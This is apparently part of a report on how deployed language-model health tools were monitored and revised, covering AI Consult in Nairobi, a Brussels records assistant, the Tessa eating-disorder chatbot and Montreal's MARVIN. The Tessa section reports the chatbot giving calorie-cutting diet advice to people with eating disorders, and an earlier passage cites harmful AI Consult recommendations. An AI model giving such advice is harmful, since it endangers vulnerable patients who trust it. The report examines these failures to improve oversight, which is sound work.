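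Patients could also report some errors, but not all. In the Mayo study, one draft mentioned a medicine that was not in the patient's chart, and another told a patient to fast before a prostate blood test that doesn't require fasting. A patient might question the medicine, but would probably follow the instruction to fast.

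## AI Consult in Nairobi clinics, adjusted while in use

Unlike tools that draft replies for clinicians to check, AI Consult checks the clinicians' own work. It reads their notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes in the history, tests, diagnosis or treatment. It does not write to patients, but it is included here because few language-model tools have such a full public record of what their developers changed once people were using them.

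Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, developed the tool with the supplier of its electronic record system. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship and treat people of all ages.

### A button that clinicians often didn't press

In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button in the patient's record and choose the kind of feedback they wanted. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) studied the tool's first eight months through usage logs, interviews and group discussions, the latter two with 42 staff. Early users had complained that the answers were too long for a busy clinic, so Penda offered a summary of one paragraph at most. Clinicians chose the summary for 61% of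 their 75,519 requests and the full version for 15%.

Use rose from 4% of visits to 47%, though other sources give different figures for the same version. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) puts the average for July to September 2024 at 46.8%, with some clinics above 75% by the end and others near 40%. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) gives about 60%. Part of the difference probably comes from what each team counted as a visit, since clinicians have little reason to ask for advice when a patient comes only for a laboratory test.

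The interviews helped explain why clinicians didn't press the button. If a case looked familiar, they often saw no need for help. Six people used the tool only for complex or ambiguous cases, and ten used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision. Staff also complained about slow internet, and about advice to prescribe medicines that weren't available in Kenya or order tests that their clinic didn't do. Seven had been sceptical or afraid at first, partly because they thought the tool might replace them. Obong’o and colleagues conclude that overconfidence will limit the benefit of a tool that works only on request, because clinicians who are wrong but confident won't use it.

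Clinicians who did ask for advice often left their notes unchanged. Physicians conducting the safety review found this in 62% of the 1,469 visit records they examined, though some of those notes may have needed no changes. They also found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the records, whereas Penda's quality team had found none in an earlier audit of 100 cases. If the true rate had been 7.8% all along, a random sample of 100 would have had only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing no harmful advice. The physicians probably applied a stricter standard than Penda's team, which is a good reason to have outsiders repeat such audits.

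### Alerts that appear without a request

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that it checks every visit automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green produces a tick. Yellow produces a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red produces a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, though they can still reject the advice.

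Penda's clinical and computing staff tested the new version extensively before launch. During the first month of live use, they also collected clinicians' comments through online surveys and discussions, and watched people working at every clinic.

| Problem | When Penda found it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Advice came after the clinician had already explained the plan to the patient | Before launch | Checks run when the clinician leaves a field, not when the patient leaves for the laboratory or pharmacy |
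| Acknowledging one red alert could set off another about a half-written note | Before launch | Acknowledging an alert no longer starts a check |
| Clinicians waited because they couldn't tell whether an alert was still coming | Before launch | A green tick when the model finds no problem |
| Too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history | Before launch | A more lenient threshold |
| Alerts asked for details Penda doesn't routinely collect and tests it doesn't offer | After launch, from clinicians' comments | Revised prompts and thresholds |
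| Responses slowed down when many clinicians used the tool at once | After launch, from watching clinicians | Faster code, with an average response in under three seconds |

As with the drafted replies, the developers made many of these changes by rewriting the prompt. To adjust a threshold, they changed the definition of red, yellow or green and added examples. A missing vital sign, such as temperature or pulse, always had to trigger a red alert, because clinicians need vital signs to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Korom and colleagues say the alerts about patients' histories were not unreasonable, but Penda relaxed that rule because acting on all of them would have changed clinicians' note-taking too drastically. The change was a compromise between thoroughness and workload, and patients have an interest in both. The paper describes co-design with frontline clinicians but mentions no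 patients taking part.

### Coaching and a score for each clinician

At first, the alerts made little difference to what clinicians did. Penda measured this with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the notes was still red when last checked. The software also ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could calculate the rate for them too. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so they concluded clinicians weren't seeing them or weren't acting on them.

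In March 2025, Penda began actively supporting users. Experienced users at each clinic advised colleagues, and training sessions presented real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient left to collect medicines, too late for advice to be much use, so coaches encouraged them to write during the visit. Each user also received their own left-in-red rate and their ranking among peers, which surprised many of them.

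The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Users also began to avoid problems before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which a first check came back red dropped from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians without the tool. But the clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates slipped back towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had disengaged.

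Ranking people by this measure is risky because a clinician can clear an alert either by improving the treatment or just by typing whatever makes the alert go away. The alerts can also be wrong. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. The colours were still informative. Independent physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits left in red, 54.0% of those left in yellow and 33.6% of those left in green. But nearly a third of the red cases had no serious treatment error in the reviewers' opinion, so a clinic shouldn't aim for a rate of zero.

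### Error rates with and without the tool

Penda divided the clinicians at 15 clinics effectively at random, giving 57 of them the tool and leaving 49 without it. The rollout lasted from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Together, the two groups handled 39,579 visits, although the paper's summary gives 39,849. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

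The error rates below cover March and April, after the coaching began. They are rounded figures calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction, March and April | Relative reduction, first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 16.7% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 13.8% |
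| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% | 4.3% |

These are substantial reductions for a tool that covers all of primary care, but the reviewers saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, so some of the improvement may be in documentation rather than care, particularly for histories. Two reviewers reading the same notes agreed only modestly on whether there was an error. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the reviewers.

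The tool also seems to have slowed clinicians down. Those who had it spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it.

### How much was the software and how much was the support

The comparison measures the combined effect of the software and the support, because no clinicians received the coaching without the tool. Telling clinicians to write notes during the visit might have helped by itself.

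In the first month, when clinicians had received initial training but no active coaching, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4.3%. Korom and colleagues take the larger reduction afterwards as evidence that the coaching worked. It may have, but the software was changing too. In the first month, responses were slow, the thresholds were still being adjusted, and early on the red alerts did not always appear reliably. Clinicians also had more practice by March.

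Chance could also explain some of the difference. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that, if the tool's true effect had stayed the same, a gap this large between the two periods would occur about 7% of the time for treatment errors and 18% for diagnostic errors. For tests, the reduction in errors was larger in the first month. The left-in-red rate is stronger evidence that something changed clinicians' behaviour after February, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from better software and how much from better support. Penda could have measured these effects separately by giving everyone the finished tool and coaching a random half of the clinics.

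A later trial came closer to testing the software by itself, because it added no incentives to use it. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025. Expert physicians rated the officers' notes, and the odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as great for those with AI Consult, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. This suggests that the finished software helps even without added incentives.

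But the trial began at the same company four days after the earlier rollout ended, so many of the clinicians presumably took part in both. Some of those using the tool in the trial had probably already been coached, which would make the tool look more effective than it was. Some in the comparison group had probably learned from using it earlier, though, which would make it look less effective.

Clinicians' responses to the alerts left much that coaching could improve. The experts examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

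### Whether patients did better, and what anyone asked them

The trial mainly tested whether fewer patients had a treatment failure within 14 days when their clinicians had the tool. Failures included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. They occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but plausible values ranged from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

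Reviewers in the earlier study found treatment errors in at least half of all visits, but in the trial only about one patient in 50 had a treatment failure. Most of what experts count as an error evidently causes no visible harm within two weeks. An unnecessary antibiotic, for example, is bad practice even if the patient soon feels well.

Both studies contacted patients, but mainly to learn how they were doing. In the first, Penda phoned patients after eight days, and only 39% answered. Among those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted. Patient satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether the treatment was right.

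When researchers asked patients for consent to join the trial, they said an AI tool would assist clinicians, but patients didn't know whether their own clinician had it. Afterwards, 826 patients answered questions on topics such as the clinician's communication and thoroughness. Satisfaction was the same in both groups, and 95% thought the visit was the right length. The answers provide little evidence about how patients feel about AI reading their notes, or how many extra minutes they would accept for a second check.

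### What nurses in China described

Interviews can reveal changes in people's jobs that an error rate doesn't measure. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education*, Tang and Xie (2026) report interviews with 16 haematology nurses at a specialist hospital in China between December 2025 and March 2026. The nurses were using a language model to help teach patients about their illness and treatment. They felt it made giving information faster and more consistent, but they had to check that the information was safe.

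They also described new responsibilities and a need for more professional knowledge. This makes sense because a model's explanation of a treatment may include things a nurse doesn't know and would have left out when explaining from memory, and the nurse has to check all of it. A hospital that counted only the time saved preparing material would overlook this work.

The nurses thought easier access to specialised information could help patients, but said some patients struggled with medical information or were unfamiliar with such tools. These are the nurses' impressions, and patients might name other obstacles. We also can't tell from sixteen people at one hospital how much time the assistant saves overall, or whether the checking takes up the time saved.

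### What engineers in Brussels learned from the logs

Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, relied much more on logs. Their hospital in Brussels, the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, built an assistant that uses documents in a patient's record to answer clinicians' questions about that patient. In a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with it. Eighteen used it daily, and five stopped after trying it.

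To see what physicians wanted, the team had a language model classify each conversation by its title and first message. Physicians asked for a summary of the record in about 30% of conversations, a particular fact in 29%, possible diagnoses in 25% and help with writing notes in 15%. These figures are a reason for engineers to focus on finding and condensing documents. The classification does not show whether the answers were right, and it can mislabel conversations that later change direction.

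The few comments physicians typed were the most useful information for repairs. One asked why the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology results, and the team traced a missing result to documents that the record system had not indexed correctly. Other physicians reported an answer in Spanish and a wait of more than three minutes. One said it was true that doctors were considering palliative care, but flagged the assistant's statement as a hallucination because it wasn't in the notes.

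Physicians rated only 47 of the 815 answers they could have rated, and none of the ratings concerned note writing. After the hospital opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students, 1,028 people used it over five months, but the share of answers they rated fell below 1%. Griot and colleagues conclude that a hospital can't rely on voluntary ratings to monitor safety. They suggest checking samples of conversations and using other models to look for unsafe answers.

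### What logs and interviews each miss

The figures from Nairobi and Brussels suggest that logged ratings depend heavily on who chooses to submit them, not just on quality.

| Tool | Answers that users rated | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, first version | 31% | 99.5% |
| AI Consult, second version | 12.5% | 94.5% |
| Brussels assistant, pilot | 5.8% | 53% |
| Brussels assistant, whole hospital | Under 1% | 47% |

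The first version of AI Consult got almost unanimous approval, even though clinicians often left their notes unchanged after using it. In Brussels, one physician complained that an answer had failed to reproduce the details of an operation but still gave it a thumbs-up, which a dashboard would count as a success.

Records of what people did are more informative than their ratings and can reveal errors in what they say. All 36 users who answered Penda's survey said AI Consult improved the quality of their care, but about a fifth of users' visits still ended with a red alert unresolved. Another 21 users didn't answer, and the disengaged clinicians may well have been among them. The silent checks on clinicians without the tool are especially valuable because they reveal problems that those clinicians missed and so couldn't have mentioned in an interview.

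Logs are much less useful for finding out why something happened. An unresolved red alert could mean that the clinician never saw it, didn't read it, disagreed with it or had already sent the patient to the pharmacy, and each problem needs a different remedy. During the first month, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged alerts, so Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen them.

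Conversations can also reveal rare benefits that don't show up in averages. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping to find an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," the officer said. One story can't show how often the tool helps, but developers can use it to look for similar cases in the records.

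A team can also use logs to choose whom to interview. Obong’o and colleagues deliberately included clinics with high and low use, so they heard from people who often ignored the button as well as from enthusiasts. In Brussels, the obvious people to interview would be the five physicians who tried the assistant and stopped using it.

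## The Tessa eating-disorder chatbot, changed after launch

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, put Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, on its website in February 2022 as a scripted programme. Later that year, the company that ran Tessa added a feature that could write new answers. NEDA says nobody told it about the change. It withdrew the chatbot on 30 May 2023, after users published weight-loss advice Tessa had given them. Penda's team also changed AI Consult while clinicians were using it, but they knew what they were changing and watched the results.

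### A script that researchers wrote and tested

Tessa delivered Body Positive, a course of eight conversations for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. Researchers at Washington University, Stanford and elsewhere adapted it from an older online programme that worked better with a human moderator. Moderators cost too much for a large audience, so the researchers tried a chatbot, with funding from NEDA. X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, supplied the software.

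The researchers wrote the replies themselves, which let them control what Tessa could say. It could still reply inappropriately, as Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*. Seven of the researchers reviewed transcripts containing 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, which took no more than 60 hours over six months. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa praised the user's hard work. The team changed the reply to thank users for thinking about the question, so Tessa no longer rewarded the answer but still didn't address it.

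Repairs also caused new faults. After the team added a reminder in January 2020, some people could not stop the messages. Chan and colleagues therefore advised developers to keep reviewing transcripts even after they consider a chatbot finished. They also admitted that they didn't know whether users thought the changes were necessary, because they had learned from what users typed but had not asked them about the design.

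*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because an algorithm judged whether each message was positive or negative. That is right, but the algorithm only helped choose among replies that people had written, so it could pick the wrong reply but not compose a diet plan.

Reasonable evidence supported the scripted version. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial that randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use the chatbot or join a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell slightly more in the chatbot group, with a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation at three and six months. The odds of remaining free of an eating disorder at six months were about twice as high in the chatbot group. The chatbot made no difference to depression, anxiety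 or how far women had adopted thinness as an ideal.

### From launch to withdrawal

| Date | Decision | Who took part | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2021 | Write and test the script | Researchers, with help from X2AI's engineers | Users, except through their transcripts and trial results |
| February 2022 | Offer Tessa on NEDA's website | NEDA, with Cass running the software | People with eating disorders, according to critics |
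| Later in 2022 | Add generative answers | Cass | Users and, by their own accounts, NEDA and the lead researcher |
| By 31 March 2023 | Close the staffed helpline | NEDA's board and managers | Helpline workers and volunteers, who heard afterwards |
| 30 May 2023 | Withdraw Tessa | NEDA, after reports from users and clinicians | Not reported |

Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, told Michigan Public that the new feature was part of a "systems upgrade" (*An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI*, 2023). *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (The Wall Street Journal, 2023) reports that Cass added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa.

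The first known complaint came in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorders charity, sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa encouraging her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps with fruit. Cass soon removed the text. Rauws told Michigan Public that the wording came from the script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the research team, denied that the team had written it. Rauws also said that NEDA reported a bad answer from the generative feature early in 2023, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, somebody at NEDA saw the new feature's output months before the withdrawal, perhaps without realising what had produced it.

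Meanwhile, NEDA decided to close a helpline that nearly 70,000 people had used in the previous year. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, helpline staff notified NEDA on 27 March 2023 that their vote to unionize had been certified. On 31 March, the board's chair told them they would lose their jobs in June and that NEDA expected a "transition to Tessa" around 1 June.

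NEDA denied the union had anything to do with it. Contacts had more than doubled since the pandemic, many callers were in crisis, and people could wait 6 to 11 days for an answer. In *Chatbots Can't Care Like We Do* (2023), a statement published by the Tech Workers Coalition, the workers said NEDA knew their concerns about working conditions were valid but refused to take meaningful action. Thompson later said the helpline and Tessa were separate decisions that people had conflated. But NEDA's own email to volunteers had encouraged people to link the two by announcing a pivot to "a moderated, fully automated resource, Tessa".

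Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried the chatbot after hearing about the closure. On 29 May, she published its advice on Instagram. Tessa had suggested losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. According to The Daily Dot's *'This robot causes harm'* (2023), NEDA's vice-president for communications commented, "this is a flat out lie". Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* reports that the vice-president briefly apologised after seeing Maxwell's screenshots, then deleted her comments.

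Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got similar advice after telling Tessa that she had an eating disorder and that her therapist had advised against losing weight. NEDA took Tessa down the next day, Tuesday 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots. (CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* dates the announcement to Wednesday, but the other reports agree on Tuesday.)

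### What NEDA and Cass said about it

The explanations changed over about a week. In VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), Thompson said "bad actors" had been trying to trick Tessa. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson quotes Rauws as still trying to work out how a "closed system" had produced such content. Rauws later confirmed that Tessa had a generative feature and said NEDA's contract covered it. Thompson said NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them.

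Both accounts of the contract could be true. A contract can allow a supplier to upgrade its software without requiring it to explain each upgrade, and a charity that gets the service free, as NEDA did, has little bargaining power. But NEDA was responsible for what it offered on its website.

The "bad actors" explanation is weak. Maxwell's first question was how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, and Conason repeated things her patients say. Anyone running such a chatbot should expect people to ask it about losing weight.

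Cass's main defence was that the feature broke its guidelines only 0.1% of the time. The figure comes from The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023), which reports that Cass found about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged over the holiday weekend. Most of the 25,000 may have had nothing to do with dieting, so the rate could be this low even if Tessa gave diet advice to everyone who asked for it, if few people asked. A more useful figure would be the share of conversations about weight loss in which Tessa gave diet advice.

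Thompson also said that more than 5,000 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaining to NEDA, but Ostroff had complained seven months earlier. People at risk of an eating disorder may also not recognise diet tips as a fault, since they may have been hoping for such tips.

Nobody has established how many people the advice harmed. The head of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, another charity, told The New York Times that the charity's helpline had taken calls from people who were very upset by their conversations with Tessa (*A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its 'Harmful' Focus on Weight Loss*, 2023).

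### Why the earlier evidence no longer applied

The trial tested a chatbot whose replies experts had written in advance. Neither the trial nor the transcript reviews provided evidence about the safety of the answers Tessa later generated. When replies are scripted, a reviewer who corrects a bad one corrects it for every user, and a team with enough time can read every reply the chatbot could give. No one can read all the possible answers beforehand once a chatbot generates its own text.

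Tessa's users had probably changed as well. The trial recruited women at risk of an eating disorder, and NEDA originally offered the chatbot to at-risk visitors, not to people who already had a disorder. After NEDA announced that the helpline would close, more people with a current or past eating disorder were likely to try Tessa. No trial had tested even the scripted version with this group.

Doctors told The Wall Street Journal that losing one to two pounds a week could be generally safe for people who need to lose weight for health reasons, so Tessa's diet advice might have passed a general check of medical accuracy. COACH's advice to seek company had a similar weakness, since it was reasonable for most people with cancer but wrong for the user who received it.

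*All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 commentary, cites a chatbot suspended in 2023, evidently Tessa, as proof that flaws can occur even after validation in randomized trials. Flaws can occur after any trial, but Tessa is a poor example because the version that failed was not the one researchers had validated. Developers should treat evidence as belonging to the version tested and ask, after every change, how much of it still applies. Changing a button's colour doesn't require a new trial, but switching from prewritten to generated replies makes a chatbot almost a new product. MARVIN's developers will face the same problem in their planned move from scripts to a language model.

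Feedback on an old version can help test a new one. The researchers had thousands of real messages, including one from a user who felt best about their body "when I was underweight and could see my bones". Cass or NEDA could have tested the generative version on such messages before releasing it.

### Safeguards that could have caught the change

As a first safeguard, a supplier should tell the host organisation and the original developers before it changes how a chatbot produces answers, and the host should be able to refuse. The notice should describe the change clearly, because a charity told only of an "enhanced question and answer feature" would not know that its chatbot was about to give advice no expert had read. Chan and colleagues had recommended tracking every change, but by 2023 Fitzsimmons-Craft was no longer involved in Tessa's development. She told WIRED that she did not know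 how the weight-loss advice had got into the chatbot (*An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice*, 2023).

The next step after notice is to retest the tool with the people it is for. In Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, Conason says that people with lived experience would have flagged Tessa's recommendations. This is very plausible, since Maxwell flagged them quickly. If one message in a thousand were bad, reviewers would need to read about 3,000 randomly chosen messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, while someone who knows what people with eating disorders ask can find the fault in minutes.

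Many of NEDA's helpline volunteers had recovered from eating disorders, which made them suitable testers. One of them, Faith Fischetti, tried Tessa on her own after hearing that the helpline would close. According to WHYY, she got irrelevant links but no diet advice, so a team should not rely on a single tester. It should also pay testers and offer them support, since the harmful replies they are looking for could upset them.

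Users need a way to report harm, and somebody has to investigate the cause of each report. Rauws said that Cass could fix flaws in less than an hour when users pointed them out, but deleting a bad sentence doesn't explain how it got there. If NEDA had shown Ostroff's screenshots to the researchers in October 2022, the researchers could have said that they hadn't written the text. That would have been a reason to check what else Tessa contained, whether or not the snack advice came from the generative feature.

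Finally, a named person should have the authority to switch the tool off, and should see reports of harm before the communications department replies to them. NEDA acted quickly once it had the screenshots. But the helpline was due to stop taking requests on 1 June, two days after the withdrawal, so people lost the chatbot and the human service in the same week. NEDA would have done better to keep the last tested version ready, so that it could go back to the script instead of offering nothing. NEDA told Upworthy Science that it would bring Tessa back only when it was confident the program would run as originally designed.

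### Rules and practice since 2023

Some American states now regulate mental-health chatbots directly. Utah's House Bill 452, passed in 2025, requires them to disclose that they are AI. It also gives suppliers a defence against some legal claims if they follow a written policy that requires testing before release and regularly afterwards and gives users a way to report harm. In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy by AI, though a prevention course like Body Positive might not count as therapy. In November 2025, the American Psychological Association advised people not to rely on generative chatbots or wellness apps in place of care from a qualified professional.

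Utah's conditions cover two of the safeguards Tessa lacked. Neither state's law is aimed at a supplier that changes a tool without telling the charity or clinic offering it, so host organisations still need contracts that require notice of changes and let them refuse those changes.

Several newer chatbots for eating disorders have used only scripted replies, and their developers involved users earlier. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) tested a co-designed, rule-based chatbot for people waiting for treatment. In the design study, *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*, psychologists and people with lived experience commented on the chatbot's tone, content and management of risk. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp,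 Marini and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of another co-designed, rule-based chatbot during its first six months of public use.

Fitzsimmons-Craft has become more optimistic about AI. In 2023, she told The Wall Street Journal that people could not yet trust it for sound mental-health advice. Jacobson, Lampe and Fitzsimmons-Craft (2025) later argued in *From Skepticism to Support* that specialised tools developed by experts can help people at risk, while general-purpose AI often responds to prompts about eating disorders with harmful content. The distinction is useful, but Tessa was a specialised tool developed by experts only until Cass upgraded it.

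Many people will use general-purpose chatbots anyway. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (2025) reports that more than half of Americans use chatbots regularly, and criticises companies for releasing popular chatbots without systematic ways to identify, report and correct harm. Maxwell could at least complain to a charity whose policies forbade the advice she received. Someone who gets the same diet plan from a general-purpose chatbot may be able to complain only to its developer, who may see nothing wrong with the plan.

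## The MARVIN chatbots in Montreal, built with patient partners since 2020

The developers of MARVIN, a chatbot for people with HIV, work at the McGill University Health Centre (MUHC) and Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering school. They are moving from answers written by people to answers generated by a language model, the kind of change that led to Tessa's failure. Unlike Cass, they are doing it gradually and with patients on the design team.

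HIV has no cure, but people who keep taking antiretroviral medicines can now live about as long as people without the virus. MARVIN answers questions from people with HIV about their treatment, in English and French. The first version identified the question in a message, picked out details such as the name of a medicine, and followed a decision tree to a prewritten answer. If it failed to understand twice, it apologised and suggested contacting a health professional. *Adapting and Evaluating an AI-Based Chatbot Through Patient and Stakeholder Engagement* (Ma, Achiche and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers had trained it on more than 3,000 questions by early 2024. The article is a "master protocol", a shared procedure for building and testing a family of MARVIN chatbots.

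### What patients changed

Jaiswal and colleagues report that conversations with patient experts showed that taking medication was the main challenge for people with HIV, which helped determine what MARVIN would do. But the team seems to have had this focus very early. The full title of an April 2020 conference poster, Ma, Sanmiguel and colleagues' *Chatbot MARVIN*, already includes the management of "adherence barriers" (things that stop people taking their medicines). Some of the researchers could also draw on interviews from 2016 and 2017 with people with HIV about missed doses. The patient experts may therefore have confirmed the focus more than they chose it.

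Patients' and clinicians' influence is clearer in MARVIN's travel advice. They suggested that it explain the rules for international trips, and it covers whether a country restricts entry for people with HIV, how to carry medicines, and how to handle time zone changes. A team thinking only about clinic visits could easily have missed this, because people don't usually see their doctor before a trip.

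Patient partners also helped to choose the outcome measures. The HIV study used standard questionnaires on whether people found the chatbot useful, easy to use and acceptable. It didn't count missed doses, although taking medication was supposedly the patients' main difficulty. In the doctoral thesis *Participatory Design and Development of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Personalized Chatbot*, the project's lead engineer, Ma (2025), plans to measure adherence and the amount of virus in the blood in later studies.

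It is less clear how much patients have vetted MARVIN's source documents. Jaiswal and colleagues describe committees with patient members that reviewed and ranked the material, but later in the article they list such committees among processes still "underway". Under the master protocol, the medical team selects, edits and validates the information. It would be sensible for clinicians to check the doses and for patients to check whether a document answers the questions people have.

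### Who decides what

The team aims for the highest level of the Montreal Model, which Jaiswal and colleagues describe as building services, programmes and research projects together with patients. Their article sets out who does what in each phase.

| Phase | What happens | Patients and other partners | Research team | Status in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs assessment | Four two-hour focus groups of about five people | Describe how they would use the chatbot and what they prefer | Mainly listens and collects data, with no stated power to decide | Completed |
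| Design | Three two-hour workshops, with committee meetings every two weeks in between | Check the content and vote on changes to the user experience | Builds and revises prototypes | Completed for HIV, in progress for children |
| Usability test | 30 people use the chatbot for three weeks | Answer surveys and join focus groups | Revises and retests if the results are poor | Completed for HIV |
| Open deployment | 12 months of access, with a questionnaire every two months | Choose when to use it and rate it | Monitors use and updates the chatbot | Under way |
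| Governance | A board reviews safety reports and weekly checks of the chat logs | Report inaccurate answers | Corrects errors | Ongoing |

The numbers come from the master protocol for all the chatbot teams and may not match what happened with the first chatbot. The HIV usability test, for instance, was meant to have three focus groups but had two, plus three individual interviews.

Patients' clearest power is their vote in the design phase. The team behind the HIV chatbot included four patients, two clinicians, two pharmacists, two engineers and several developers, so the other members together could have outvoted the patients by a simple majority. Jaiswal and colleagues don't explain the voting rules. Patients have no vote on whether a chatbot is good enough to release. On Arnstein's ladder, their role resembles partnership in decisions about content and screens, but is closer to consultation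 in decisions about release.

The master protocol and Jaiswal and colleagues describe governance differently. In the protocol, the researchers read the chat logs every week, while a board that includes expert patients meets once a year and answers questions by email. Jaiswal and colleagues say the board reviews the weekly checks but has no fixed schedule of meetings. The frequency of review matters because an error can be dangerous. Ma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells someone who is late with a dose to stop the medicine. A board that meets once a year can set rules for handling such an answer, but someone else has to notice it.

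Jaiswal and colleagues admit that the balance of power often favours researchers and technologists. To correct this, they recommend voting and co-authorship, and two patient partners co-wrote their article. Co-authorship is harder for people with HIV, many of whom face stigma. The usability study credits a Patient Expert Committee but keeps its members' names confidential, so members can't use the paper to show that they contributed.

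### How 28 people rated the scripted version

*The first AI-based Chatbot to promote HIV self-management* (2024), published in the February 2025 issue of *HIV Medicine*, reports the usability test. Of the 40 people who enrolled in 2021, 28 finished the required 20 conversations in three weeks and answered the survey.

| Measure | Average score | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Usability (0 to 100) | 69.9 | 68 |
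| Acceptability (6 to 30) | 23.8 | 24 |
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 5 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 5 |
| Intention to use it (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 5 |

The percentage of people who would enthusiastically recommend MARVIN was 14 points higher than the percentage who would not recommend it.

These are decent scores for a first version, but the evidence that MARVIN passed is weak. Acceptability just missed its target. Leaving out one very dissatisfied participant raises it to 24.2, but that person's opinion counts too. The averages are also imprecise because they come from only 28 people. A rough calculation gives plausible ranges of 64 to 75 for usability and 22 to 26 for acceptability. The master protocol requires later chatbots to beat both targets by a statistically significant margin, and MARVIN's scores would have failed that test. The 12 people who withdrew may also have liked it less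 than those who stayed.

Interviews with nine participants help explain the ratings. The interviewees liked getting quick answers that experts had checked, and one man said he could ask "shame questions" without feeling guilty. They disliked having to rephrase questions, and one complained that MARVIN asked him every time which medication he took. Several wanted MARVIN to start conversations itself.

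One participant received different advice from his doctor and from MARVIN about taking medicines when travelling across time zones, and he preferred MARVIN's. Ma discusses this as a matter of trust, but someone also needed to check which advice was right.

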